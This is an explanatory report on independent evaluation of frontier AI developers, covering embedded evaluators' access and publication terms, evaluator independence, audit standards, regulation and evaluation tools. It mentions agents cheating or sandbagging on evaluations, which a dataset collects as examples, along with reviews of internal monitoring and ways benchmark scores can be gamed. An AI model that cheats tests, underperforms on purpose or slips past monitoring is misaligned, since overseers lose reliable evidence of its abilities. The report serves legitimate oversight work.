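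Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it found. If it has no access to those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn that the company would not attest to something, but they may not learn what it was.

One sensible reason for such a rule is that employees make mistakes, and one person's casual remark may misrepresent a large company. A formal statement is also more useful to readers because OpenAI has to stand behind it.

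One purpose of interviewing employees is to check what their employer says, which is why METR asked for interviews during its 2025 review of Anthropic. But under the attestation rule, evidence that contradicts OpenAI may need OpenAI's confirmation before anyone can publish it. Asking for that confirmation could also reveal which employee talked, especially if only a few people knew the fact.

OpenAI selects the employees who take part in these conversations, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If someone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This would make it difficult for an employee to raise a concern in confidence.

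### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to be independent of the companies they assess, which means controlling their own reports, having no other significant business with the company, and accepting no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce and METR do well by this standard, since neither takes payment for its assessments. Transluce does accept computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, and could hardly work without them. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have declined.

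The Forum also asks companies to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them explain where they disagree. OpenAI has four assessors, while METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier. But OpenAI's four mostly study different things, so they will rarely be able to contradict one another.

On transparency, Anthropic comes closer to what the Forum wants. The letter would limit redactions to protecting intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would set a time limit on the redaction process. Anthropic's narrow categories, set in advance, broadly fit these limits. Transluce's agreement clearly exceeds them, because it lets OpenAI ask for the removal of any non-public information and bars publication of results about internal-only models. OpenAI does better on access to its board. Transluce will give its complete report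 to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take concerns directly to the committee.

The letter calls for protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Transluce's published terms cover neither. Funding may matter less to an evaluator that takes no money from the company, but future access still matters a great deal. Transluce hopes to return in 2027 on terms that are not yet final, so it has some reason to avoid antagonising OpenAI.

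Finally, the Forum wants assessors to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff. The only exception is for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. METR's access at Anthropic is close to this, although it excludes model architecture and legally privileged material, which goes further than the letter allows. The OpenAI agreements give much less access than this. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

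These comparisons rely on what the parties chose to announce. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions of its work, which should allow a fuller comparison. The letter also lists METR's report on rogue deployments and SecureBio's principles as early uses of the standard. If more evaluators reported their terms this way, readers could compare agreements without piecing the terms together from blog posts and news stories.

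### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Several safety researchers think it hasn't. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. She probably means Apollo and Transluce, since OpenAI's descriptions of their access mention researchers who can provide context. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks conversations with staff help assessors find their blind spots, which is hard to do through an approved list.

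thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was a large part of the original case for embedding. An assessor can do excellent work on one training run without learning whether the company ignored a warning about another.

OpenAI replies that the industry has no agreed standard for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can request statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

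Ahmad's claim seems fair, because training checkpoints, reward data and raw chains of thought are valuable evidence that outsiders have rarely had. But Altman promised something broader, and Transluce's own description suggests that OpenAI has not delivered it. When OpenAI announced the programme, it cited its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments of safety controls. It did not mention Altman's pledge, and thezvi takes this omission as a sign that the company may be backing away from the pledge. The pilots could still lead to broader access, as OpenAI says it intends.

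The dispute intensified because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The researchers have accused OpenAI of retreating from the pledge. Mikita Balesni says that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

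Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken a rule about sharing information and still be right about the pledge. We can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what they shared and which rule it broke. Either way, thezvi's worry about the effect on other employees is reasonable. People who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may be reluctant to speak frankly to an assessor, even with permission.

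### Protecting trade secrets

Developers worry that evaluators will carry valuable knowledge to competitors. An evaluator who works inside a company may learn how it trains its models, overhear unrelated plans, or later take a job at a rival. According to Reuters reports carried by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI both feared leaks and sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more open as negotiations went on.

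Anthropic withholds model architecture partly because evaluators may also work with other developers. It says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment requires them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

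Embedding can also make sensitive access safer. A remote evaluator needs passwords or keys that work over the internet, and an attacker who stole them might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. On site, a developer can require assessors to use its computers, record what they open and check anything they take away. Charnock and colleagues point to patent cases, in which the other side's experts inspect source code on the owner's secured computers and cannot take copies.

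METR and Redwood Research tested such an arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and issued them devices that never left the building. METR and Redwood still described their access as deep, so strict physical security need not prevent a serious investigation.

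The publication terms were much more restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Escorts and company laptops stop assessors from leaving with code, but that security concern doesn't justify keeping readers from knowing that something is missing. The November agreements are better because they let Apollo and Transluce say how redactions affected their conclusions.

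Contracts can require evaluators to wait before joining a competitor, to stop them taking what they know there. Some senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. AI developers' own employees can often move straight to a rival, so an evaluator with a strict waiting period might pose less risk than an employee.

Assessors can also work with samples. A developer's full collection of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and rewards used to train a model, is valuable to competitors. A few dozen environments chosen at random would reveal much less about how to build a rival model, but might be enough to show that the rewards encourage cheating. The sample has to be random because a developer choosing the examples could leave out the worst ones.

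Besides competitors, companies worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. In the United States, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites assessors may therefore create evidence that someone later uses against it, a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing scrutiny. The contract can require evaluators to warn the developer about legal demands and seek confidential treatment where the law allows. Charnock and colleagues think developers will mostly have to accept the remaining risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything damaging would be worth little.

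The hardest cases involve information that is both a trade secret and important evidence of risk. For example, a figure for training efficiency might show how quickly a company's models are improving and also help a competitor catch up. If Anthropic redacts such information, METR can tell the public whether it thinks the redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see Transluce's evidence in full and can press the company to act on it, even if the evidence is never made public.

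## Who pays, chooses and requires evaluators

METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions without losing income, because Anthropic doesn't pay it, but it could still lose its desks at Anthropic's offices. Nearly every evaluator depends on developers for money, free use of models or permission to enter their offices, which gives it a reason to avoid disputes with them.

### Donations and free models

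METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, pooled charitable funds, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). Donors may spread their commitments over several years, so METR's annual income has not necessarily grown fivefold. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and with this much money committed, no single company could force it to close by withdrawing support.

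METR accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In an older forum post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it was then open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

Donors put pressure on evaluators too. Most people who give to METR do so because they worry about losing control of AI, and they may be more willing to renew a grant to an evaluator that keeps finding danger. They also influence which questions evaluators study. METR plans to spend the new money on autonomous capabilities, AI that improves AI, monitoring systems and incidents, among other things. Someone more worried about chatbots' effects on teenagers would probably have to fund a different organisation.

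Developers also give METR a lot of free model use, which it needs for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR doesn't count this as payment, but OpenAI's credits for the Hugging Face investigation alone were worth about $400,000. With $71 million in commitments, METR could probably buy the tokens if a developer stopped providing them, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model. Developers were involved in 12 of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists, and the other three were on Chinese models.

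Refusing payment removes one source of pressure but leaves another that is probably stronger. METR's September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text.

### Fees, products and public money

The pressure is most direct when the developer pays a fee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, expects evaluators that rely on the big developers for revenue to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Freedman is promoting a rival scheme in which the government licenses evaluators, but his worry is reasonable. An accountant with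 hundreds of clients can afford to lose one, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and if an evaluator embarrassed one, the others would notice.

Some evaluators sell products instead. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown this year from eight employees to about 30. Businesses choosing between models have good reason to want accurate scores, which gives companies that sell to them a reason to provide them. It's less clear who would buy tests for severe harms. A bank might pay to learn which model reads contracts best, but it probably wouldn't pay to learn whether a model would sabotage its successor. Selling products can also give an evaluator an incentive to report alarming results. For example, more companies will want Apollo Research's monitoring software if they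 think their agents misbehave.

Public money avoids both problems, but publicly funded testers still need a developer's consent unless the law obliges it to hand over the model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had worked with Anthropic before, and people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that the decision caused concern inside the institute.

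Anthropic thinks governments or a pooled fund should pay evaluators in the long term. Developers or donors would pay into the pooled fund, and someone else would hire the evaluators. A developer could then no longer punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract, although it might still obstruct the work.

### Is the independence real?

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman makes the most developed version of the objection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He starts from the case for embedded evaluators, which is that developers already employ people to check their products, so the only reason to bring in outsiders is that they are independent. He then asks whether the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind September's open letter on embedding, are independent.

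Bak-Coleman describes a loop in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long funded research on AI risk. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman acknowledges exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

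Bak-Coleman takes his test for independence from METR. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should write down the details of any potential conflict among the people working on an assessment, imagine publishing those details in full, and ask whether a reasonable person with no link to METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman invites readers to apply this test to the whole loop, with BP and Shell in place of the AI companies and an environmental group in place of the evaluators. He expects that few people would call such a group independent.

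The comparison is effective but I think it obscures the direction of the bias.

The charities in the loop Bak-Coleman describes have spent years paying people to look for dangers in AI, so their money might just as easily lead evaluators to exaggerate those dangers as to play them down, whereas oil money would be expected to produce reports that go easy on oil. Evaluators also depend on AI companies for access, which gives them a reason to understate dangers, and there's no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Bak-Coleman gives no example of an evaluator softening a finding, but his argument is partly about legitimacy, and that part doesn't need one. When Anthropic removes most of the evidence from a METR report, readers have little to go on except METR's reputation.

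A separate complaint is that developers choose their own evaluators. Experts raised it in a Reuters story, carried by CNA, when Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. This would be a problem even if every evaluator worked for free, because a company can invite the evaluators it finds easiest to deal with, which gives those who want an invitation a reason to be accommodating.

### How good are the replies?

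METR's main reply is its conflict-of-interest policy, in which it promises to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. The policy's test is how things would look to a stranger, which is sensible because most people are poor judges of their own bias. But METR applies the test itself, and the passage Bak-Coleman quotes covers the staff who work on an assessment, whereas his complaint is mostly about donors.

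David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responded that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. This response has the same gap, since it leaves out investors, whose wealth may also depend on how Anthropic does. METR could settle much of the question by publishing how much each large donor gives and which of them hold stakes in developers.

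The movement of staff between developers and evaluators is harder to avoid. Most people who know how a frontier training run works learned it at a developer, and an evaluator that refused to hire them would understand less of what it saw.

Another reply is to use several evaluators at once. Anthropic expects developers to do this in the long run, and in October it was also in talks with Hugging Face. Using several evaluators helps less if they share the same weaknesses. Suppose each of three evaluators has a one-in-five chance of going easy on a developer. If their reasons are unrelated, all three will do so in one case in 125. If the cause is a shared donor, it could be one in five. Bak-Coleman's loop therefore matters more for this reply than for any single evaluator. Adding a university group or a government institute with different funding would do more good than adding a fourth nonprofit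 with the same donors.

The best evidence for METR's independence is that it lost neither funding nor access after publishing a critical review. In May 2026, METR called the evidence in part of Anthropic's February risk report inadequate and said it expected Anthropic to change the public version. METR announced its $71 million in funding that August, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. This was a fairly mild test, however, because METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. Nobody yet knows what would happen if, a week before a model's launch, METR concluded that the model was too dangerous to release.

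### Accenture and Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that Anthropic would pay for their work directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum would be $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its best six months, though it's not clear how much of that would go to Accenture as fees.

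The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt its Claude models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would use Anthropic's coding tool. In Accenture's press release, Amodei called this "our largest ever deployment". Accenture, Anthropic's paid evaluator, is therefore also its customer and sells services built on its models. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, it would damage a product its parent company recommends to clients.

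This conflicts with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer. It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, which, according to Clubic, require evaluators to hold no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably doesn't depend on any one client, as Anthropic could argue, but the people at Faculty whose jobs the contract pays for may depend on this one.

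The arrangement has some points in its favor. Anthropic justified the direct funding by the urgency of the work, and a large consulting company can supply people faster than a nonprofit can. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. Accenture has some reason to be strict, because its clients will blame it if a model it recommended does serious damage. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* also notes that the deal isn't exclusive. Anthropic can use other evaluators, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers.

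If Faculty reported a serious flaw, the finding would be very credible, since Accenture would be publishing it against its own interest. A favourable report would be much weaker evidence to an outsider, unless an evaluator without the business ties had examined the same systems and agreed.

### What would make it an audit

Most of this work falls short of an audit in the financial sense, though people often call it auditing. METR used to be careful about this distinction. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots that lacked the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought third-party evaluators should have.

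*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more strictly. An auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. A capability test such as METR's time horizon is not an audit in this sense, because it measures a model without checking it against a claim or a standard. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer because they check claims using private evidence, but each covers a particular report or section, and there is no accepted standard for how good the evidence has to be.

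An audit would also be much broader. Brundage and colleagues want auditors as a group to examine deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Audits should cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can cause harm without being released. Auditors should state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when those assumptions stop being true. METR already does something like this when it limits a conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models.

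The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues considered the highest level in practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's claims and assess risks across the company. AAL-4, the top level, would let them rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

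METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max belongs near the bottom of this scale, because METR assumed that OpenAI's unverified assurances were true. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, since it can examine internal systems and question staff. Even that team would struggle to detect deliberate deception, because it cannot be sure that it has seen every system.

Brundage and colleagues also propose remedies for the conflicts that Bak-Coleman describes. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between companies and auditors. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a friendly auditor. A body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

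The paper's more than 40 authors include Dattani and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Bak-Coleman could fairly add it to his chart, since some of the people proposing the rules would be subject to them. The rules would still make things harder for evaluators with something to hide.

### Who requires outside evaluation

Until recently, developers invited evaluators only if they wanted to. That has begun to change, but the new rules vary widely in what they require. The table draws on Charnock and colleagues for the European and Illinois provisions and on CNBC for the rest.

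| Measure | Date | What it provides for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | 2025 | Independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations | Applies to companies that sign the Code |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | A third party audits the developer's compliance every year | Mandatory for large frontier developers |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | A framework for independent verification organisations | State law |
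| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | A state registry of AI auditors | State law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Companies partner with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Independent verification organisations at federal level | None: still a bill in October 2026 |

The European provision, Appendix 3.5, covers model testing, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of the law, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks and the measures it takes against them. A developer with a weak framework might pass the audit without anyone running a new test on its models. But the audit happens every year, even if the developer has no new model to release.

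California's laws build on an idea that Fathom introduced in June 2025. The government would license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Freedman argues that government oversight would keep these organisations from becoming beholden to the companies that pay them. Oversight would help most if the state could revoke a licence for careless work, since an evaluator would then have something to lose by being too lenient. But a licensing scheme or a registry doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire an evaluator.

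Anthropic backed both Californian bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, though it would prefer a federal requirement. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced with drafting help from Fathom, would bring the same kind of organisation into federal law. OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors that it supports that part. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards this approach.

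The one-page White House Accord is much weaker. It encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called it "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The accord also lets companies decide whom to hire and what to show them.

None of this amounts to a professional qualification for evaluators like the one accountants have. The European Code comes closest, because it requires external evaluators to be independent and "adequately qualified", but the developer appoints them and so makes the first judgement about whether they are. The sentence that creates the Illinois audit duty requires an independent third party but doesn't mention expertise, and neither does the Accord's phrase about auditors. Under Fathom's model, the licence criteria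 would serve as the qualification. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with several tiers of accreditation and separate endorsements for specialities, so that a team good at testing biological risks couldn't present itself as expert in computer security.

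## What evaluators publish and who uses it

Readers can't yet rely on a licence or professional qualification to decide which evaluators to trust, so they have to judge the work itself. Evaluators help by publishing software, some of their tests and a lot of data, but they keep most of their hardest tests private.

| Item | Use | Terms and state | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Running tests on models | MIT licence; several evaluators use it | Users pay for the models they test |
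| Inspect Evals | Ready-made tests | Open source; accepts outside contributions | Models may have trained on public tests |
| METR's public tasks | Learning how METR builds and scores tasks | Source code for many tasks; an early "beta" release | Leaves out METR's private tasks |
| METR's time horizon data and code | Recalculating METR's results | Public for the original and revised task suites | Doesn't include the private tasks |
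| Docent | Searching records of what agents did | Open to outside users | Users supply their own records |

Open-source licences differ, so anyone who wants to redistribute these tools should check the licence in the original repository. Copies on other sites can also be out of date, because evaluators keep correcting tests after publishing them.

### Inspect and the tests that run on it

The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, *Inspect*, has built-in features for prompting a model, giving it software tools to use and having another model grade its answers. The European Commission describes an Inspect evaluation as having three components: a dataset of prompts and target answers, a solver that carries out the test, and a scorer that grades the results.

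Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can spot mistakes in laboratory protocols. The dataset would contain protocols with known mistakes. One solver might ask the model to find the mistake, and another might let it search the web first. Because the components are separate, the researcher can swap solvers without rewriting the questions, which makes it easy to measure the effect of better elicitation.

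METR built its own program for this work, *Vivaria*, in 2023. It has since moved to Inspect, which it recommends for new projects in Vivaria's documentation. Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework before making a similar move. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo thought evaluators would do better to work together on common problems, such as building secure sandboxes for agents. METR has also published *Hawk*, which runs Inspect on many cloud machines at once and stores the results in a database. An outsider can therefore learn the software that these evaluators use every day, though a bug in Inspect could now affect all of them.

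Changing the software used to run a test can change the scores. When METR ran five models on its original tasks with both Vivaria and Inspect, GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect. Only GPT-4o and o3 showed statistically significant differences in their task scores, so the gap for Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance. Someone who reruns a published test with different software and gets a somewhat different number hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

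AISI created Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes it as a repository of dozens of community-contributed benchmarks on subjects including coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute's catalogue, *Evals*, lists the number of samples in each test, which gives a rough idea of how precise a score can be. The catalogue's version of AgentBench, a test of models as agents, has 26 samples, while Aider Polyglot, a coding test, has 225. If a model gets half the samples right, the 95% margin of error is about 19 percentage points on AgentBench and 7 on Aider Polyglot. Two models that score 45% and 60% on the AgentBench samples could easily be equally good.

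### The parts of a METR task

METR released its first public tasks with guidance on elicitation and an example of a full evaluation procedure. It warned in *Resources* that it expected many bugs. The tasks would take an experienced person up to about a week, but few are at the hard end. They test general engineering and research skill more than any particular dangerous ability.

The notes below show how a task like munge_data, from Kwa and colleagues, fits METR's published format. In this 56-minute task, the agent works from example files to write a script that converts data.

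**Environment.** The agent works on a machine that contains the example files and the software it needs. According to METR's *Implementation*, a guide for task authors, the agent's account can't open the administrator's files, so the task's author can hide information in them. Some tasks add a second machine, such as one with a graphics processor for machine learning.

The agent gets its instructions in a written prompt. METR generally gives the people it pays to attempt its tasks the same instructions and tools, so that their times are a fair basis for judging the agent.

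**Scoring.** The author writes a function that takes the agent's submission and returns a score. For munge_data, the function could run the script on files the agent has never seen and compare the output with the correct output. If the agent could read those files, it could write a script that just prints the answers.

**Human time.** Before writing any code, the author estimates how long a person would need and what the work would cost, as METR's *Specification* recommends. METR later replaces the estimate with times from real attempts if it has them.

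A second person does a trial run of the task. The task's author can then write an automated test that recreates the final state of that run, submits it and checks that it gets the expected score. This catches scoring functions that reject correct work and so make models look less capable than they are.

### Recalculating a time horizon

METR's time horizon page links to the raw data and the analysis code. Outsiders can use these to refit the curve, change how much each task counts or leave some tasks out, without paying to run a model. They can also look for mistakes like the one METR corrected in March 2026 in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values.

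Rerunning the models is harder. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the revised suite, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. The stored results are the only remaining evidence about those unavailable models.

METR's page also describes the checks behind its final scores. METR first adjusts its set-up on a small development set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before METR settles the scores. An outsider who accepts those scores relies on the reviewers' judgement, which mattered a great deal for GPT-5.6 Sol.

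### Reading transcripts with Docent

The transcript of a failed run usually shows why the agent failed, but a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. Transluce built Docent to summarise, group and search large collections of transcripts. For example, a user might ask why a new version of a model does worse than the last one and get a report that cites the runs behind each claim, so the user can check it.

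Transluce's *Analysis Plans* distinguishes queries from readings. A query filters or counts, for example by finding every failed run longer than an hour, and always gives the same answer. In a reading, a language model interprets the text, for example by judging whether the agent gave up too early. Readings need much more checking because the answer can depend heavily on how the user words the criteria, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation.

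People without transcripts of their own can start with MALT, a dataset METR published. It contains examples of behaviour that undermines evaluations, such as cheating and sandbagging. Some examples arose naturally, and METR deliberately prompted others.

### Why most tasks stay private

METR asks people who store task code on GitHub to keep the repository private so that the code doesn't end up in the training data of future models. A model that has seen a solution may reproduce it without being able to solve the problem. For the same reason, when METR tests open models on its private tasks, it uses only computing providers that agree not to retain the data.

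Even a small leak would inflate a model's measured horizon. The model from earlier, with a two-hour horizon, succeeds at 35% of four-hour tasks. If it had memorised the answers to a fifth of all the tasks, it would pass that fifth of the four-hour tasks and 35% of the rest, or 48% in total. Its measured horizon would be close to four hours, twice the true figure.

Keeping the solutions secret may not stop developers from training models for the tasks. *HCAST* describes each task in the collection it presents, which supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could use these descriptions to create or buy similar practice problems, and that training on cybersecurity contests would raise a model's measured horizon. Such training would teach real skills, but METR's chart would then exaggerate the model's progress on other kinds of work.

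Keeping tasks private also has a major drawback, because outsiders can't find the faults in them. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, about a third of the suite in total. The tasks generally had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors, or were easy to cheat on. To its credit, METR found these problems itself, but a reader with only the run data would see a model fail a task without being able to tell that the task was broken.

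Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check METR's figures for how long tasks take people. METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in the revised suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. An expert who could read a task could challenge its estimate. If METR published a few tasks from each difficulty level and retired them from the test, outsiders could check a sample, though METR would have to keep paying for replacements.

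### What a result needs before readers can judge it

A score alone tells readers very little. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Most of them work at evaluators or research groups, including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

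| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, a sample question, and which scores would raise or remove concern |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded them, and how the developer checked the grading |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts and tools |
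| Model performance | 3 | Typical and best scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did and who they were, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have disproved it, predictions, the time allowed for review, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives. A test with a human baseline, for example, doesn't need an explanation of why it lacks one.

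Readers need more than the virologists' baseline to interpret o3's score on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions, so chance alone could move the score by about five points either way. Readers would also need to know whether o3's safeguards were active, because refusals would have lowered its score.

The criteria on interpretation are the most demanding for a developer. If a developer states beforehand which result would change its mind, it can't easily explain that result away later. Reporting how much time staff had to study the results before release would also show whether they had a real chance to act on them.

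Small changes to a test can also mislead readers. For its report on o3, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a published benchmark, with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but readers who compare the score with earlier ones need to know about the change.

Some details could help an attacker if published. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show these details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The same approach would work for private tasks. Readers still couldn't inspect METR's tests, but they could learn that a competent independent body had done so.

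STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every criterion by thoroughly describing a poor test. Its first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three developers' reports from spring 2025. Those reports predate the standard, so any gaps reflect what was normal at the time, not a developer ignoring the standard.

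### When a finding changes a decision

Developers often cite outside results without showing that they acted on them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, included AISI's finding about simulated supply-chain attacks. Readers learn of a serious problem but can't tell whether the finding affected the release.

OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models. The best-documented change it describes is a revision to its own test of gpt-oss after outside assessors reviewed its methods. But OpenAI doesn't say their comments changed its decision to release the model. METR published a summary of its part in that review on 23 October 2025, about eleven weeks after the release, so the public couldn't use it to judge the decision at the time.

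While reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report in 2025, METR asked questions about training that led Anthropic to correct part of its argument, though the conclusion stayed the same.

METR's study of Anthropic's acceleration may have been more consequential. After the study, Anthropic said it had crossed its own threshold for stronger security and monitoring. METR's work may have contributed, but Anthropic had all the same data. The company had also not yet decided what to do about crossing the threshold.

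These cases probably understate the evaluators' influence. If a tester finds a weakness and the developer fixes it before release, the published report may mention neither. A developer that wants credit for listening to outsiders could publish each of their recommendations and what it did in response, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

Governments mostly learn from their own testers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, AISI tells ministers how quickly abilities and safeguards are changing, which is useful even if no decision about a particular model depends on it. METR also works with AISI and gives technical help to the European AI Office, but it doesn't name any decision that resulted from this work.

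### Forecasts built on METR's trend

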